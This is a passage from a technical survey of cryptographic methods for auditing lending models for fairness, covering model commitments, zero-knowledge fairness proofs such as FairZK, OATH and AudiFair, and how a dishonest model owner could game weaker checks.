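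The credit model is more practical to audit. Even with two parties, one of whom may cheat, testing 10,000 applicants would take little more than three hours. Lenders who use simple models could spare the time for a hidden test like this, and Pentyala and colleagues argue that an audit can take longer than a prediction someone is waiting for.

### Cheaper ways to bind the model

Segal and colleagues left finding a more efficient alternative to hashing as an open question. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) later measured how much hashing slows predictions. They tested Arc, their system for auditing models that run in secure computation, with three computing parties. For a network with 3.9 million weights, the SHA-3 check for a single prediction took more than thirty hours over a long-distance connection. On larger models, hashing and an older alternative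 made a prediction 250 to 6,000 times slower. Hashing therefore cannot keep the overhead to 25% in a system of this kind.

Arc replaces the hash with a commitment to a polynomial. The owner treats the weights x₁ to x_d as coefficients of g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d·z^d and publishes a short commitment to g, which a regulator could sign in place of the hash. The check at a prediction then goes as follows:

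1. The owner commits to a random number ω and enters it into the secure computation along with the weights.
2. The parties jointly draw a random number β.
3. From their shares, they compute ω + g(β) and reveal the result.
4. The owner proves that the polynomial and the random number in its commitments give the same result at β.

The third step needs little communication because everyone knows β, so each party can multiply its own shares by the powers of β and add them up without exchanging messages until the final result. The random ω prevents that result from revealing anything about the weights. If the owner enters different weights, the two polynomials agree for at most d values of β, and the chance of drawing one of them is negligible because β has so many possible values. The proof in the last step concerns only the polynomial's value at β, while the prediction itself still runs in secure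 computation.

Arc's check takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, at least ten times as long as the prediction. If the same servers handle many clients, they can keep the checked shares of the model and skip most of the check for later predictions. An applicant who computes directly with the lender, and only once, would need the whole check. Even so, for large models there is little reason to compute SHA-3 inside a secure computation instead of using Arc.

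Agrawal and colleagues offer a faster check for owners who have a reputation to lose. The owner prepares about 34,000 fingerprints of the model in advance, each with its own random pattern. At each prediction, the client picks one pattern and the circuit recomputes only that fingerprint. The circuit condenses each block of 1,024 bits to a single bit before hashing, so it needs only about half an AND gate per bit of the model. In their experiments, the check ran 60 times faster than SHA-3.

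However, the guarantee is weaker. With the recommended settings, a swapped model can match up to five eighths of the fingerprints, so the client has at least a three-in-eight chance of catching a swap. If it catches one, it has evidence of cheating that it can show to anyone. An owner who swaps models routinely has less than a 1% chance of going undetected over ten predictions, but one who cheats a single applicant may well go undetected.

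Another option is to require signed inputs. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022; presented at Asiacrypt 2024 as *Compute, but Verify*) proposed a way to add signature checks to a broad class of secure computations, so that the parties can verify that a trusted authority signed each hidden input. The parties could use this method to check a regulator's signature on a model. It could also prevent applicants from using invented incomes, if an employer or tax office signed the figures beforehand.

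## What have zero-knowledge proofs added, and are they ready for audits?

Since 2021, researchers have built several systems in which a model owner proves to outsiders that a hidden model meets some standard of fairness. The owner commits to the model and then gives a zero-knowledge proof of a statement about it. That statement varies between systems, so what a regulator or client can conclude from a valid proof varies too.

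### The first systems

Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues presented Confidential-PROFITT in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It works for decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes/no questions. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the owner proves that it trained the tree under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the training data. The auditor has to trust the owner to supply honest data. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, point out that a dishonest owner could construct an "easy" dataset on which the model looks fair. They put Confidential-PROFITT's running time at 0.0005 seconds per client, but each client also needs a separate proof that the certified tree made the decision.

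FairProof (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each client a certificate of individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly whatever group they belong to. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can matter in lending. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving the same share of each group, yet treat individuals very differently by choosing the most creditworthy applicants from one group and the least creditworthy from the other.

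FairProof was slow, however. Franzese and colleagues report that each client waited almost four minutes for a certificate from a network with only 130 parameters.

### A bound computed from the weights

To prove the result of a fairness test, an owner normally has to prove every prediction in it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid this by calculating an upper bound on the demographic-parity gap from the model's weights and two statistics for each feature, such as income:

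- δ is the difference between the two groups' averages.
- Δ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group.

A statistics office might publish these figures, or a third party could calculate them from a private dataset and prove the calculation correct. The bound then holds for any population that fits the statistics. Anyone with the owner's commitment can check the proof.

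Logistic regression adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If w stands for the weights and |w| for the same weights without minus signs, the bound is

gap ≤ ¼ · |w·δ| + ½ · |w|·Δ.

The first term accounts for the difference between the groups' average totals, and the second allows for individuals who are far from the average. The factor is a quarter because raising the total by 1 raises the score by at most 0.25.

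For a neural network, the calculation goes layer by layer and uses each weight matrix's spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Calculating this norm inside a proof would be slow, so the owner calculates it outside, from eigenvalues and their matching vectors, and proves that these fit the matrix. The proof also has to show that the vectors are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, the owner could submit one small eigenvalue repeatedly and leave out the largest, which determines the norm.

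This method is fast. On a single core of a laptop processor, the proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. For a logistic regression with 38 features, it took 3 milliseconds.

But the bound is too loose to certify a model. A fairness gap cannot exceed 1, but the bounds for the nine logistic regressions that Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 1.17 to 11.74. For nine neural networks, they ranged from about 10 to more than 2,000. The measured demographic-parity gaps were all below 0.25.

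Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models with the same architecture. In their experiments, models with lower scores had smaller gaps, but the differences were not proportional. Two networks trained on the Adult Income data had gaps of 0.095 and 0.007, yet scored 57.0 and 54.8. The researchers had also made some models fairer by limiting the spectral norms used to calculate the bound, so lower scores would be expected for those models.

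A lender could even improve its fairness bound without changing its decisions. Suppose it approves everyone whose logistic-regression score is above 0.5, which means everyone whose weighted total is positive. Dividing all the weights by 250 keeps every positive total positive, so the same people get loans, apart from any changes caused by rounding. But the bound for the least fair Adult Income model would fall from 10.32 to 0.04, within a limit of 0.05. The same trick works on the last layer of a neural network.

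The bound limits the gap between the groups' average scores, and after the division all the scores are close to 0.5. The bound would limit the gap in approvals only if the lender approved each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their score. So a regulator who wants to know about the gap in approvals has to test the lender's decisions directly.

### Checking a sample of real decisions

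A certificate based on a fixed test set can become outdated when different people start applying for loans. Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, address this by certifying the decisions a model makes in use. Their system, OATH, works as follows:

1. A client sends its data to the owner and receives a decision. Each side signs what it sends.
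2. The client sends the auditor a hash of the data and the decision, which reveals neither.
3. At the audit, the owner commits to its records of all decisions and proves that the fairness gap in them is within the limit.
4. The auditor and owner select random records from each group. For each one, the owner proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the client's hash.

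Cryptographers call this approach "cut-and-choose", after the way two people share a cake, with one cutting and the other choosing. The owner must commit to all its records before learning which ones it will have to prove, so it cannot falsify only the ones it won't have to prove.

Changing one decision moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group, so to shift the measured gap by ε, an owner must falsify at least a share ε/2 of one group's records. If the auditor checks ν records per group, the chance of missing every false one is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. An owner who shifts the gap by 0.01 has about a 5-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection with 3,800 checks per group, and a 0.7% chance with 1,000. These chances don't depend on how many decisions the owner made, so 7,600 checks in total are enough for a million clients.

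This audit protects groups much better than individuals. If the owner cheats one client in a million and the groups are equally large, the audit has less than a 1% chance of finding that client's record. In the 2021 protocol, by contrast, every client checks their own prediction.

Each OATH audit recalculates the gap from all the decisions made since the last one, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it from a test set. If new applicants fare worse under the model, the next audit can reveal it, but by then the lender has already turned people down. If audits are far apart, older, fairer decisions could also hide a recent problem.

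OATH hides clients' data from the auditor but not from the owner, who also learns each client's group. This matters less in lending, where the lender has to read the application anyway. Franzese and colleagues assume that the parties do not collude and that the owner cannot invent clients. A lender that could invent clients might fill its records with fake approvals for the disadvantaged group.

In the 2024 version, a client needed about 0.23 seconds for a decision. The audit took about 83 minutes for logistic regression with 7,600 checks. For larger models, the researchers estimated the times from the speed of an existing proof system. Their estimate for an image network with 42.5 million parameters was 9.7 seconds per client, averaged over a million clients, or about 112 days of computing in total, including an initial certification.

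Newer proof systems could make audits of simple models much faster. Zhang and colleagues proved 7,600 logistic-regression predictions in about a second, but they left out the comparison with clients' hashes, which took up most of the original audit's time.

Rathi and colleagues, a group of MIT students, extended OATH to individual fairness. One of their checks compares every pair of clients, or about 500 billion pairs for a million clients. Another runs the model a second time for each client with only the group changed, and requires the same decision. This second check needs less computation, but any model that does not take the group as an input passes automatically, even if it uses a client's postcode that reveals much the same information.

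### Certifying a model before anyone uses it

Masserova and colleagues designed AudiFair to audit models without involving real users. The owner commits to a model before deployment, both sides use coin tossing to prevent manipulation of the test data, and the owner proves the test result. They tried it on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. With 100 trees of depth 3 and 10,000 test cases with 10 features each, proving took 42 seconds and verifying took 2.

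Such a model is small, with at most 700 yes/no questions and 800 end values, but it is a realistic choice for lending. The number of test cases may be a bigger obstacle than the cryptography. Under the repaired Claim 1, with two labels, 5,000 cases in each of two groups and δ at 0.05, the regulator has to add a margin of 0.045 to the measured gap, so a model would pass at a limit of 0.05 only if its measured gap were no more than about 0.005. Four times as many cases would halve the margin, and the proof would still take less than three minutes if the proving time grows in proportion. But the regulator would have to find 40,000 suitable cases, and new ones for the next audit.

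The table compares these systems with the 2021 protocol. The times are for different tasks, so a shorter time does not mean a better system.

| System | What it measures | Test cases hidden from owner | Client's input hidden from owner | Model | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 protocol | Error rates, equalized odds or demographic parity | Yes | Yes | None timed | None reported |
| FairProof | Individual fairness | Uses client's input | No | 130 parameters | 236 s per client |
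| FairZK | Bound on demographic parity | Uses group statistics | No | 47 million parameters | 343 s for the bound |
| OATH | Group fairness of actual decisions | Uses clients' inputs | No | 130 parameters | 97 min for certification and audit |
| AudiFair | Fairness on a test set | No | No client takes part | 100 trees of depth 3 | 42 s for 10,000 cases |

The newer systems can be much cheaper because the owner runs the model on data it can read.

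### What a proof can settle in an audit

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness proof on American mortgage applications from 2022. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved the demographic-parity figures for each in under four seconds. The combined demographic-parity gap was within 0.0029 of the true value for the held-out test data. Proving how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes took about 15 seconds per batch.

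The researchers then used SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on the risks of banks' models, to list what else a bank supervisor would want to know. Some of these questions have numerical answers. A supervisor can set a limit for the fairness gap, the error in predicted default rates, or the change in the applicant population since the last review, and the bank can prove that it is within the limit. Uddin and colleagues have implemented only the proofs for the fairness gap and the error in predicted default rates.

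Other requirements are harder to turn into numbers. The guidance calls for independent validation, and the proposed proof relies on a digital signature as evidence of it. The signature shows who approved the model but not whether that person was independent or examined it carefully. For conceptual soundness, Uddin and colleagues propose comparing the model's performance with an approved benchmark's, but a model can predict well for reasons that a supervisor would reject.

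Their own experiment shows why someone has to look at the data. A placeholder code in the mortgage records was counted as a real value, which distorted the fairness gap. The researchers found the error because it made the proof fail. A less extreme error could have produced a valid proof of a wrong number.

In lending, an investigator would also have to ask where the outcome data come from, because a bank knows whether someone repaid only if it gave them a loan. It cannot directly measure its errors on the people it rejected. A proof about the model also would not show whether loan officers override its decisions or whether the bank discourages some people from applying.

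ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets auditors ask a wider range of questions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. The owner first proves that it trained the model on a dataset it has committed to. Auditors can then request any calculation on the hidden data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works in the training data. They must know what to look for and express it as a program, and they cannot examine documents or data outside the commitment.

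### Adoption and the alternatives

None of these papers reports that a regulator, court or company has accepted a zero-knowledge fairness certificate. The US government's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing* demonstrates how a model owner could use cryptography to measure performance across groups on sensitive data it cannot access directly, but it does not commit any agency to accepting the result.

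Bank supervisors may have little need for such certificates. Uddin and colleagues note that banks often give examiners the model weights and validation data along with their reports. Sharing these is slow and risks leaks, but it lets examiners investigate anything that looks suspicious. A proof is more useful to people who will never get such access, including applicants and consumer groups.

Companies that want to prove compliance without disclosing data mostly use secure hardware, according to Uddin and colleagues. The model and the test data go into an isolated part of a processor, called an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement about the program it ran. Like the 2021 protocol, an enclave can hide the owner's model from the regulator and the regulator's cases from the owner, and it runs at close to normal speed. But the regulator has to trust the processor's manufacturer,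 and researchers have broken the protection of Intel's SGX enclaves with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. For a large model, an enclave may still be a better choice than weeks of cryptographic computation.

A company can also give outsiders access under contract, as Upstart did with Relman Colfax. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' cooperation.

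Depending on the agreement, such outsiders can follow up on unexpected findings and question staff. But the public has to trust their judgement and cannot check that the company uses the model they examined. A commitment to the model, with proofs for a sample of its answers, could help with that check.

Such proofs are still a long way off for large language models. According to Uddin and colleagues, the largest models in fairness proofs have tens of millions of parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, more than 20,000 times as many as the largest network in the FairZK experiments.

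Single predictions can now be proved for larger models. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that speed, proving the 7,600 answers in an OATH audit one after another would take 79 days. The auditor would also have to define unequal treatment in free text before comparing any rates.
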